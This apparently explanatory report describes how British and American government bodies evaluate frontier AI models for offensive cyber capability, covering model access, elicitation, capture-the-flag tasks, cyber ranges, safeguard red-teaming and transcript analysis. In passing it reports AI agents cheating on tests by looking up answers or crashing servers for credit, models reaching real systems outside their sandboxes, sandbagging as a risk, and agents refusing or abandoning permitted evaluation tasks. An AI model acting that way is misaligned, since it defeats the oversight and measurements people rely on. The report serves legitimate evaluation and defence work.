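# How governments test frontier AI for cyber capabilities: protocols, secure test environments and reporting thresholds

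## What a government evaluator of AI cyber capabilities does

Since 2023 a few governments have built teams that measure how well advanced AI can carry out cyberattacks. The British and American teams have published the most about their work. They study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026. A model that can read, write and repair software can also find faults in it, including some that let an intruder in, even though developers do not build these models as hacking tools.

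Much of the concern is about AI agents, which use software tools and can attempt an intrusion that a chatbot could only explain. A model on its own takes in text and produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program, known as scaffolding, that passes the model's output to tools such as a command line and feeds the results back. The model then produces its next step, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for hours.

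Britain divides the work mainly between two bodies. The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government research organisation that tests frontier models before and after release. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on defending their networks.

The US testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was renamed in autumn 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists unclassified evaluations of cyber and other risks as part of its remit. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, also helps protect the government's classified networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security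 Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and private companies defend their networks. It rehearsed the response to an AI-related attack with companies in a four-hour exercise, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*.

### Why a state measures for itself

AI developers test their own models for hacking ability. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave its reasons for adding publicly funded tests in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). At the time, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them. There was no common standard for their quality, and governments could not verify the results. The department also wanted evaluations free of commercial pressure, and it argued that only governments can test for national-security risks, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge.

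Evaluating AI capabilities calls for a state body because some of the necessary knowledge is secret, especially in cyber. To judge whether a model's skill matters, an evaluator has to know what real attackers can already do and what still holds them back. Intelligence agencies hold much of that information and cannot share it freely with a company. A competent private auditor could address the complaints about standards and commercial pressure.

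A government also tests models to get warning in time to prepare. This became more pressing in autumn 2026, when the NCSC observed more AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) dates the rise from September and reports the agency's view that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness. Testing can show what the next models will make possible, whereas a count of such attacks describes what criminals do with models already in circulation.

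When the UK's AI Security Institute was set up, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology stated that the institute would not be a regulator, would not decide whether a company may release a model, and would not declare any system safe. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published a year later in October 2024, gives a scientific reason for the same restraint, arguing that the science of evaluation is too young for an evaluation to serve as a certificate.

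### Three activities under one name

Red-teaming means testing a system, with permission, by attacking it as an adversary would. Armies and security firms used the term long before AI evaluators did. In AI it now covers three activities, each used to answer a different question.

One task of a government evaluator is to measure a model's offensive cyber capability. Evaluators build a mock system and have the model attack it. They usually want to test the model without its protections, because the aim is to learn what it could do for someone who had bypassed them.

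Human evaluators also test safeguards by attacking the model's protections. These include the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and cyber classifiers, which are filters that a developer runs to block dangerous cyber requests or outputs. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, its red team introduced an automated method in February 2026 that generates jailbreaks, or techniques for getting past such protections, against the best-defended systems. Safeguard testing can lead directly to repairs. OpenAI and Anthropic made security improvements after CAISI and AISI examined their systems (NIST, 2025).

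The remaining activity is using a model to find weaknesses in the government's own systems before an intruder does. In an exercise they published in July 2026, AISI's engineers used frontier models to search the institute's research platform for mistakes in its cloud settings. The useful result is a list of things to fix, and it matters little whether people helped the model find them.

Readers who confuse the first two activities will misread the results. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported success on the institute's hardest simulated network, with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. This result is evidence of the models' ability, but safeguard testing is needed to assess how easily a member of the public could get the same help from the released product. The reverse mistake is just as easy, because a model that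 refuses every harmful request may still be a very able attacker once somebody finds a jailbreak.

### One evaluation from start to finish

To evaluate offensive capability, an evaluator first chooses a model and asks its developer for access. In its first year, AISI picked systems that it expected to match or surpass the best then available, using training compute as a rough guide. It prefers to start testing before the public release, an arrangement known as pre-deployment access. *Early lessons* asks for both the version that customers will use and a "helpful only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse, because testers who meet a refusal learn something about the safeguards but very little about the model's underlying ability. It also asks for a way to switch off the surrounding safeguards, the means to train the model further, and regular talks with the engineers who know it best.

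According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025), evaluators choose tasks by first working with the NCSC and other security partners to identify scenarios in which AI could contribute to serious damage, such as an attack on critical national infrastructure. They then define the capabilities a model would need in each scenario, for example gathering intelligence on a target, finding vulnerabilities or developing malicious tools, and write tests for those capabilities. This order matters because the Institute had found that performance varies greatly between areas of cyber work, so evaluators can infer little about the other areas from a low score in one.

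The simplest tests are sets of questions. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle, scored by computer, in which the agent has to find a hidden string called the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent can attempt a whole attack, which requires linking many steps and recovering from its own mistakes. Human specialists also probe the model directly. For this, the AI Security Institute pairs cyber experts with AI experts and records how little human input an agent needs to finish a task. It does so because it believes quick automated tests often miss what a sophisticated attacker could get from the model. Evaluators can also compare people who have a model's help with people who have only an internet search. These studies measure the benefit to a real user most directly, but they are slow.

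Because expert time is scarce, AISI's 2024 scheme arranged the methods in tiers. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A surprising improvement over earlier models would trigger one to two weeks of more manual work, and a large or worrying jump would justify several weeks of full expert red-teaming. The institute described this as an ideal it was working towards. It did not yet know how often the automated tests would miss an ability that the more manual ones would have caught.

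Evaluators next build the target machines and give the agent its tools inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine what the agent can reach. They then turn to elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompts and computing budget. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Tuning prompts on the tasks that are later scored makes it look stronger, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing. A completed attack proves that the agent can carry it out, but an agent that fails might have succeeded with different tools or a larger budget. In 2024 AISI conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could.

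The agent then attempts the task, usually several times, because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Evaluators can give credit for intermediate milestones as well as the final goal, which shows how close a model is to an ability it does not yet have. They compare the scores with those of human experts or novices and of earlier models.

They also need to read the transcripts of what the agent did, because it may have captured a flag through a flaw in the test. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that a setup error by the evaluators gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start on the hardest range. That range also had no simulated security team watching for the intruder, and a reader needs both facts to interpret the score.

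AISI staff draft much of the report before the model arrives, including the methods, the scoring rules and the form of the expected claims. Scientists call this preregistration. It saves time when a release is days away and makes it harder to choose a flattering or alarming interpretation afterwards. The developer should receive the findings before release, while it can still strengthen its safeguards. Government officials and security partners also receive them. The public sees only a selection. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, said that it kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and that it would withhold proprietary and national-security information from published results.

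### What an agency needs

Five requirements follow from this sequence: access to models, skilled people, sound tests, a contained environment and a route for the results.

Government evaluators depend largon developers' consent for access to models. CAISI, for example, reached agreements with xAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind that provide for evaluations before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Because an unreleased model is a commercial secret, AISI gives each developer and each test a code name, and limits information to named lists of staff. It has also asked for guarantees that developers will not log test sessions, since the logs could reveal the questions. Evaluators need no permission to test open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, but they may not get access before the public does. They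 also need continuing access to released models, because a new tool or a large update can change what a model can do.

Cyber evaluation requires an understanding of both AI and intrusion, which few people have. Machine learning specialists may not recognise a realistic attack, and penetration testers may not know how to get the best out of a model, which is one reason for the mixed teams. The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year and priority access to publicly funded computing. Those resources cover all of its research, including biology and human influence, so cyber testing alone requires less.

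Tests take longer to build than to run, so an agency that starts writing them when a model arrives will finish too late. By May 2025 AISI had more than 80 automated cyber evaluations. Such tests become less useful as models improve, because a task that every new model solves can't distinguish between them. During 2026 frontier models became too capable for many of the tests evaluators had built.

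The test environment must keep intruders away from unreleased models and from records of how to misuse them, which is why AISI commissions regular attacks on its own development systems. It must also keep the agent being tested from reaching real systems outside it, which proved harder than many had assumed. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026.

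An evaluator needs a way to get its results to people who can act on them. When AISI published its result on the hardest range on December 1, 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post addressed to organisations of every kind. A day earlier, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had cited a letter from AISI before a parliamentary committee, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter was about the control of AI in general, not a single cyber test, but it shows how directly AISI can reach the top of government.

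Someone must still judge whether a finding is serious enough to send through a path of that kind. In 2024, AISI said it aimed to decide this in advance by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger an agreed response, and defining which test results would count as crossing them. It was also still working out how to tell a developer about a finding that touched on national security.

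## 2023 to 2024: the first government test teams and early access to models

Britain's AI Safety Institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the prime minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived that June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, according to the Taskforce's first progress report (2023). The government made the Taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month Bletchley Park hosted the first international AI Safety Summit.

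The United States set up the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) within NIST in the same month. The institute later became CAISI. On April 2, 2024, UK AISI and US AISI agreed to test models jointly and to share research, access to models and staff, according to UK AISI's list of announcements.

### Recruitment and money

The Taskforce found hiring harder than anything else. According to its second progress report, pay for machine learning researchers had risen sharply, and the leading companies also offered prestige and a chance to learn (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The government could not match the salaries, so it appealed to recruits with the chance to build the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Hogarth measured progress by the team's combined years of frontier research experience, which rose from three in June 2023 to 50 in early September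 and 150 by the end of October. These figures do not show how many of the recruits understood computer intrusion.

The institute took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and by May it had more than 30 technical staff, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*. It also drew on outside security expertise, with the director of GCHQ on its advisory board and the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits among its first partners.

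The government put an initial £100 million into the Taskforce. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology then promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The Taskforce also helped to launch Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, because researchers outside industry had far less computing power than those inside it.

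### Access by promise

In June 2023 several large AI companies promised the British government early and deeper access to their models. The Taskforce named Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. The new institute's founding paper said only that the government would seek the same access for the institute. At Bletchley, leading developers, including Meta, agreed with 11 countries to collaborate on safety evaluations. These commitments were voluntary, so each company could still decide which version of a model to hand over, how early, and with what controls.

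By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release. *Our First Year*, by Ilott, then the institute's director, and Leung, then its chief technology officer, reported that AISI had evaluated 16 models by November and had worked with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. AISI also tested models that were already public, so the total does not show how much access it had before release. *Our First Year* also reported that the government planned to give the institute a basis in law.

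Anthropic let AISI test a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and AISI shared the results with its American counterpart. A forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that this access was probably as shallow as it could be, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. It contrasted this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn safeguards down or off. The argument about Anthropic is weak because it rests on the company's silence, but the post is right that evaluators with shallow access can miss an ability that users later find with more time and better techniques.

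US AISI signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and further American agreements in 2026 added more developers. The early arrangements also grew to cover safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes were given several versions of its jailbreak defence to test before the company deployed them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

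### The first published cyber tests

AISI published its first cyber results in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* on May 20, 2024. It tested five language models already in public use, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow to conceal their identities. Of the 105 capture-the-flag tasks in the tests, 83 came from a public competition for high-school students and 12 from one for university students. Experts wrote the other 10 privately, because a model might have seen the public tasks and their solutions during training.

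Each model ran as a simple agent with a command line, a tool for running Python code and a way to edit files. For the harder tasks, AISI added the kind of specialised software that human competitors use. A model had three attempts at each task and passed the task if any attempt succeeded.

AISI found that the most capable public models it tested solved more than half of the high-school tasks. On the university tasks, they sometimes managed to reverse engineer a file, working out what a program does without its source code, but they made no progress on any other type of problem. Cryptography was the hardest subject overall. The models did about as well on the private tasks, which suggested that they were not simply recalling solutions.

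This was thin evidence for a judgement about cyberattacks, and AISI acknowledged that the public challenges were designed for teaching and might not cover the most relevant skills. But the models also did poorly in its tests of general software work. Two completed 20–40% of the tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, and none completed a longer one. When AISI used basic jailbreaks, every model in its safeguard tests answered almost every harmful question at least once in five tries. In the spring of 2024, the models' lack of skill therefore limited what an attacker could get from them far more than their refusals did.

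The scores from 2023 and 2024 are now out of date. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That is almost a sixfold increase each year, and two models released after the estimate substantially exceeded the trend.

### Two joint tests before release

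The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. Each institute ran its own tests, and they worked together on methods and interpretation. They gave the developers initial findings before each release and published their reports afterward, on November 19 and December 18. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), which accompanied the model, mentioned the government tests but not their results.

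In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described two sets of capture-the-flag tasks. UK AISI's set had 47 tasks, 32 of them private. Expert reviewers rated each task by who could solve it. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience, and a "practitioner" has three to ten. The scale continued through experts to well-resourced nation states, but UK AISI had no tasks at the nation-state levels.

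The American set was Cybench, a public collection of 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. Models had ten attempts at each task in both sets, and the main score was the share of tasks solved at least once. The institutes chose this measure because a user can often tell when an attempt has failed and try again. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) used the same task sets for o1.

| Task set | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
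|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| British tasks, technical non-expert | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| British tasks, apprentice | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |

Neither model was a clear, large advance over those already available. On Cybench, the difference between Claude and the best comparison models was smaller than the measurement error. On the same tasks, o1 did better, solving every task that any comparison model solved and three more, all in cryptography. On the British tasks, o1 did no better than Claude.

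The apprentice scores need particular care because the institutes gave o1's result as 46% in their summary but 36% in their detailed results. Claude's score rose from 36% in the first report to 46% in the second, a difference of about one task, as the reports used 14 and 13 apprentice tasks.

Cybench also records how long each task took the first human team to solve it in competition. Claude, o1 and the comparison models solved no task that had taken the first team more than 75 minutes, and some tasks had taken many hours. The 75-minute mark describes the limit of the 2024 models better than the percentages do.

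AISI's staff also tried helping Claude with tasks it had failed. On one hard task, it consistently found two of the three vulnerabilities but could not complete the central step, even with further hints. On an apprentice-level task, it failed to produce a working attack even when the testers supplied the strategy and an outline of the code. Someone with modest skill could not have got Claude through these tasks with a few suggestions.

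The institutes acknowledged that their tests could have missed some of the models' abilities. They had limited time with the models, used one basic agent design, and spent much less on computing than a human expert would have cost. They expected users to get more out of the models. Halving the allowance of 100 messages per attempt lowered Claude's Cybench success rate by less than one percentage point, so a larger allowance seemed unlikely to help it much. But o1 kept solving tasks after the other models had levelled off, an early sign that a fixed allowance could hide part of a model's ability.

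The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the evaluators had to adapt their agents to work around this. AISI said it could not assess the full extent of the model's abilities in the time available. It also ran no automated tests of social engineering (deceiving people into giving access) or of knowledge about critical infrastructure. On the American side, the tasks came from public competitions, but specialists from CISA and the NSA helped interpret the results by reading transcripts and commenting on how realistic the tasks were.

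### Which models, when and with what access

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its lessons on October 24, 2024, two days after the release of the upgraded Claude. It acknowledged that choosing models by their training compute could miss other systems that posed a risk. It wanted a better way to predict which systems might show a worrying jump in ability.

A single test before release also leaves gaps. AISI suggested testing a released model after it is changed, and a model still in training when it overtakes the best existing one. A better agent framework or a new way around safeguards could also call for another test, because either can make a model more dangerous even if its developer has changed nothing.

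AISI wanted versions of a model without refusals or safeguards, and enough time to test models before release. One option was to do most of the testing on a "proxy" model, an earlier version similar enough to the final one, but AISI did not yet know how to define "similar enough". This mattered soon afterwards, when the institutes tested a faulty early version of o1 and declined to make any claim about how other versions would perform.

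### Arguing that a model is not capable enough

A low test score is reassuring only if an argument connects it to the harm in question. In August 2024, UK AISI took the view in *Safety cases at AISI* that existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so arguments based on capability tests were enough. Three months later, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out such an argument in full for cyber capabilities in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They worked at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

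A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long written them. The template covers the simplest kind of AI safety case, an "inability" argument that a model could not do serious harm even with no safeguards.

The argument starts from the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and it covers familiar and novel attacks separately. Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so the developer has to show that it will monitor for novel attacks after release, revise its safety case if they appear, and take the model offline quickly if necessary.

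For familiar attacks, the developer first lists risk scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure at the level of an apprentice. The developer needs to examine only the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

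The next step is to choose proxy tasks, which stand in for the real attack. Here, the proxies are two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The developer sets the pass mark by estimating how well non-experts and apprentices would do with only an internet search.

Finally, evaluators run the model on the tasks and show that they tried seriously to elicit its capabilities. If the model scores below the apprentice mark, they infer that it could not raise a non-expert to apprentice level and that the scenario is therefore not a concern. Reaching the same result for each of the easiest scenarios supports the overall claim about familiar attacks.

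The step from proxy task to real attack is especially fragile. Goemans and colleagues preferred to set the pass marks through experiments with people, but volunteers may be less motivated than real attackers. Developers also have a commercial incentive to choose tasks that their model will fail. The joint tests of late 2024 would have supplied only weaker evidence for this step, because their difficulty levels came from expert ratings and competition records rather than from such experiments.

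Elicitation is the other weak point. A state attacker could make a model far more useful by training it further on private data, such as a collection of unpublished vulnerabilities. The model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging), although Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of it. They suggested setting the pass marks low, so that a moderate underestimate would not hide a dangerous ability. The monitoring promised for novel attacks also has a gap, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

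These doubts matter more as scores rise, because a single error in the tasks, the threshold or the elicitation could reverse the conclusion about a model just below the threshold, while a model far below it leaves room for such errors. In its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, UK AISI accepted that confidence in the argument should fall as results approach a threshold, but left open where the thresholds should lie. It expected that developers of more capable models would have to show that their safeguards would prevent misuse.

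## 2025 to March 2026: test protocols and the first cyber ranges

Scores on AISI's cyber tests rose quickly in 2025, approaching levels where an error in a test could change the conclusion. In late 2023, models succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models succeeded about half the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). A few months earlier, AISI had tested the first model to complete any of its expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience. Over the same period, AISI documented how it gets a model to perform at its best and began to check systematically how agents had earned their scores. It also built simulated networks large enough that an agent had to carry out a whole attack.

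### From repeated attempts to one score

UK AISI's narrow cyber suite is a set of capture-the-flag tasks, each testing a skill such as reverse engineering or breaking into a web application. Each task has a difficulty tier and an estimate of how long a cyber expert would need to finish it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert judgement for the rest. The tier and the time estimate measure different things, since a task can require rare knowledge but take little time.

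The joint tests of 2024 counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. For its trends report, AISI instead measured how reliably each model succeeded. It ran each model ten times on each task and averaged the success rates across all tasks. A model that solved every task exactly once in ten attempts would score 10% under this rule and 100% under the earlier one.

AISI also calculated a standard error for each average, which indicates how much the score might change with a different sample of similar tasks. The formula is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the task scores and n is the number of tasks. For example, if a suite has 71 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is nearly 5 percentage points, so a gap of that size between two models is weak evidence that one is better. An agency that wants a more precise estimate has to write more tasks. More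 attempts at the same tasks would help only slightly, because n counts tasks, not attempts.

The standard error covers only this kind of chance variation, not the error from a test that brings out too little of what a model can do. AISI acknowledged that its figures might be too low for that reason. It often could not train the models further, did not give them as much computing power as they could use, and did not always build an agent to suit the model.

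### Eliciting a model's full ability

Elicitation had depended on the habits of individual researchers, so different teams' results were hard to compare. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which AISI published in July 2025, describes a checklist that its evaluation scientists spent two months introducing across the institute.

Researchers first establish a baseline, the model's score before anyone tries to improve it. They need this to tell whether a new prompt or tool helped. They also decide what type of analysis to do and run a small pilot study, which can expose a broken tool before they spend the main budget.

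The checklist also guards against data leakage, where the scored tasks influence the tuning. Another risk is that the practice tasks differ too much from the scored tasks, so improvements in practice may not carry over to the scored results.

Much of the remaining work relies on practical skill. Researchers find and fix gross failures, check that the agent has suitable tools, and try prompting techniques that might help, such as asking the model to reason step by step. They can also generate several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI asks its researchers to report what failed as well as what worked, so that colleagues do not repeat the effort. It treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as norms that will change with experience.

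AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. In a more modest example of its own, researchers spent two weeks rewriting one leading model's instructions, improving its command-line tool and changing the agent's design to suit longer tasks. AISI reported in December 2025 that, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the new agent's success rate was 9.8 percentage points higher than that of its previous best agent. The new agent could also reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a non-optimised one needed. AISI reported the gain for its development tasks, which it uses for tuning, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks may have been smaller.

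A national agency also has to decide which kind of attacker to imitate. A criminal with little training may be able to write a better prompt but not to build a team of cooperating agents, while a state can do both and pay for the computing. AISI therefore sees elicitation as a way to relate a model's score to particular kinds of attacker. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, issued a best-practice document that guides outside evaluators in choosing tests, designing a protocol and running elicitation experiments.

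### Checking that a success or failure is real

Even with careful elicitation, a score measures only outcomes. To learn how agents reached those outcomes, AISI examined 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. The agents were based on nine models, each of which had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times.

AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reported in October 2025 that some of the failures had little to do with hacking ability. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. AISI had told the agents to use a tool at every turn, but two did so less than half the time.

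Giving up is harder to interpret. Several agents often abandoned difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they complained that the task could not be solved with the information provided. This lack of persistence would also weaken an attacker's agent, but a few lines of instruction may fix it, so evaluators have to try adding them before they record the behavior as a limit of the model.

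Evaluators need to scrutinize successes as well. In late 2025 CAISI used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, by which it meant exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators built it. On Cybench, the public collection used in the 2024 joint tests, some agents had looked up answers on the internet. On an internal set of tasks about known software vulnerabilities, some had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and the scoring program had given them credit. NIST put successful cheating at 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts and 4.8% of the internal ones, and described both figures as lower bounds. The first figure is negligible, but the second is as large as many of the differences between models that evaluators try to detect. CAISI advised evaluators to close such loopholes, state the rules in the prompt and agree on what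 tools each test allows.

People cannot read thousands of transcripts of this length, and an AI model that reads them can make mistakes. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) proposed a procedure that combines human and AI reading. The group included staff from AISI, CAISI and the non-profit evaluator METR. Analysts first state what they want to know and put the transcripts into a searchable database. They then read a sample themselves. Suspiciously short successes are worth reading because the agent may have found a shortcut, and so are failures on easy tasks by a model that solved harder ones.

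In their example, a model did unexpectedly badly on Cybench. The analysts read the low-scoring attempts and found that the agent had sometimes declined a key step as too dangerous or stopped halfway through. They searched all the transcripts for words typical of a refusal, but this missed many cases because models refuse in many ways. They therefore narrowed the question from why the agent had failed to whether it had refused, which a more capable scanner could check. A scanner is a program, often based on a language model, that marks a chosen behaviour in each transcript.

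To make the result defensible, people next label a subset of the transcripts and compare their labels with the scanner's. According to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, one person may be enough if the question has a clear answer, but a question of judgement can need several. The analysts use the counts only after this comparison. If they find many refusals, they go back to elicitation, and if they find a missing tool, they repair the test environment.

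### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which even a sound score on separate puzzles doesn't establish. An early AISI range had nine flags, and the published results covered the first three, each tested in isolation. By late 2025, models were increasingly able to capture the easiest of the three but rarely captured the other two.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, published in March 2026, tested AI agents on full sequences of attack steps. Experts had built two networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities in which each step of an attack makes the next one possible. "The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. "Cooling Tower" has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment.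 Both begin after the intruder has gained initial access to the network. An agent's score is the number of steps it completes.

AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It made fewer attempts with large token budgets than with small ones, and did not run the two oldest models beyond 10 million tokens. The counts below are for The Last Ones and come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published the following month.

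| Model | Attempts averaged up to 10 million tokens | Attempts averaged up to 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 10 |

With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8 with the same budget, so the difference of 8.1 steps measures how much the models improved in 18 months.

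When AISI raised the limit to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. The model was the same, so the further gain of about six steps came from letting it work for longer. An attacker needs no extra skill to get this gain, only the money for the tokens. Comparing GPT-4o's 1.7 steps with Opus 4.6's 16 would mix the effect of changing the model with the effect of raising the token limit. The results do not show how GPT-4o would have performed with 100 million tokens, and it may have been unable to use them.

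AISI found that performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of steps. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, and Opus 4.6 gained a little under two steps from each. At that rate, completing the remaining 16 steps would have required nearly 400 times as many tokens. In April 2026, a newer model became the first to finish the range, within the same limit of 100 million tokens.

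The best single attempt in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%). AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so by that measure the agent completed about 43% of the work. The step count overstates the agent's progress because the later steps take longer. The time estimate is uncertain, since AISI's later publications put the whole range at 20 hours.

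On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and the best attempt reached three. These models were the first to complete any steps reliably. The results are weak evidence about attacks on industrial equipment, because an agent has to get through ordinary office-type systems before it reaches the control system. AISI noted that a later model, which failed on the same range, got stuck in those office-type systems.

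An attempt costs little compared with an expert's time. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that attempts at AISI's narrow tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Doubling the upper figure suggests that an attempt using the full 100 million tokens on a range would cost roughly $120, though the actual cost depends on the model's prices. For an evaluator, the expense comes from repeated attempts. Five attempts at each of 71 narrow tasks would cost about $3,500 per model at the average price, before trying a different prompt or scaffold.

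The ranges were easier than many real targets because they had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real networks often have. Agents also faced no penalty for actions that would normally trigger an alert. AI Security Institute (AISI) staff started each attack inside the network, so the results do not show whether a model could have broken in. Success on a range is therefore evidence about small, poorly defended networks that an attacker can already access. AISI planned to add monitoring and a live response to intrusions, partly because it expected undefended ranges to soon become too easy to distinguish between the strongest models.

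### How much a token limit hides

Before late 2025, a larger token budget rarely changed a test result, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI and the security company Irregular tested whether this was still true by running parts of their private test collections on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each consisting of the model's output and the response to it. Both used a form of compaction, which shortens the earlier history of an attempt so that the model can keep working within the limit on how much text it can take in at once.

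AISI reported that the recent models made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. Older models also gained, but less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Such a difference could put the same model on either side of a capability threshold. The samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to measure any single success rate precisely.

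To help evaluators choose a budget, Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If five attempts at $10 each produce one success, the cost per success is $50. The figure is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the additional tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is useful for judging what an ordinary criminal could afford. An attacker who badly wants one particular target may spend well beyond that budget, so a national agency also needs to know what happens at higher budgets.

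AISI followed this with a broader study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which covered cyber, software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. It drew on tests of ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts at each task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The evaluators told the model whether it had completed the task but gave no hints about partial progress.

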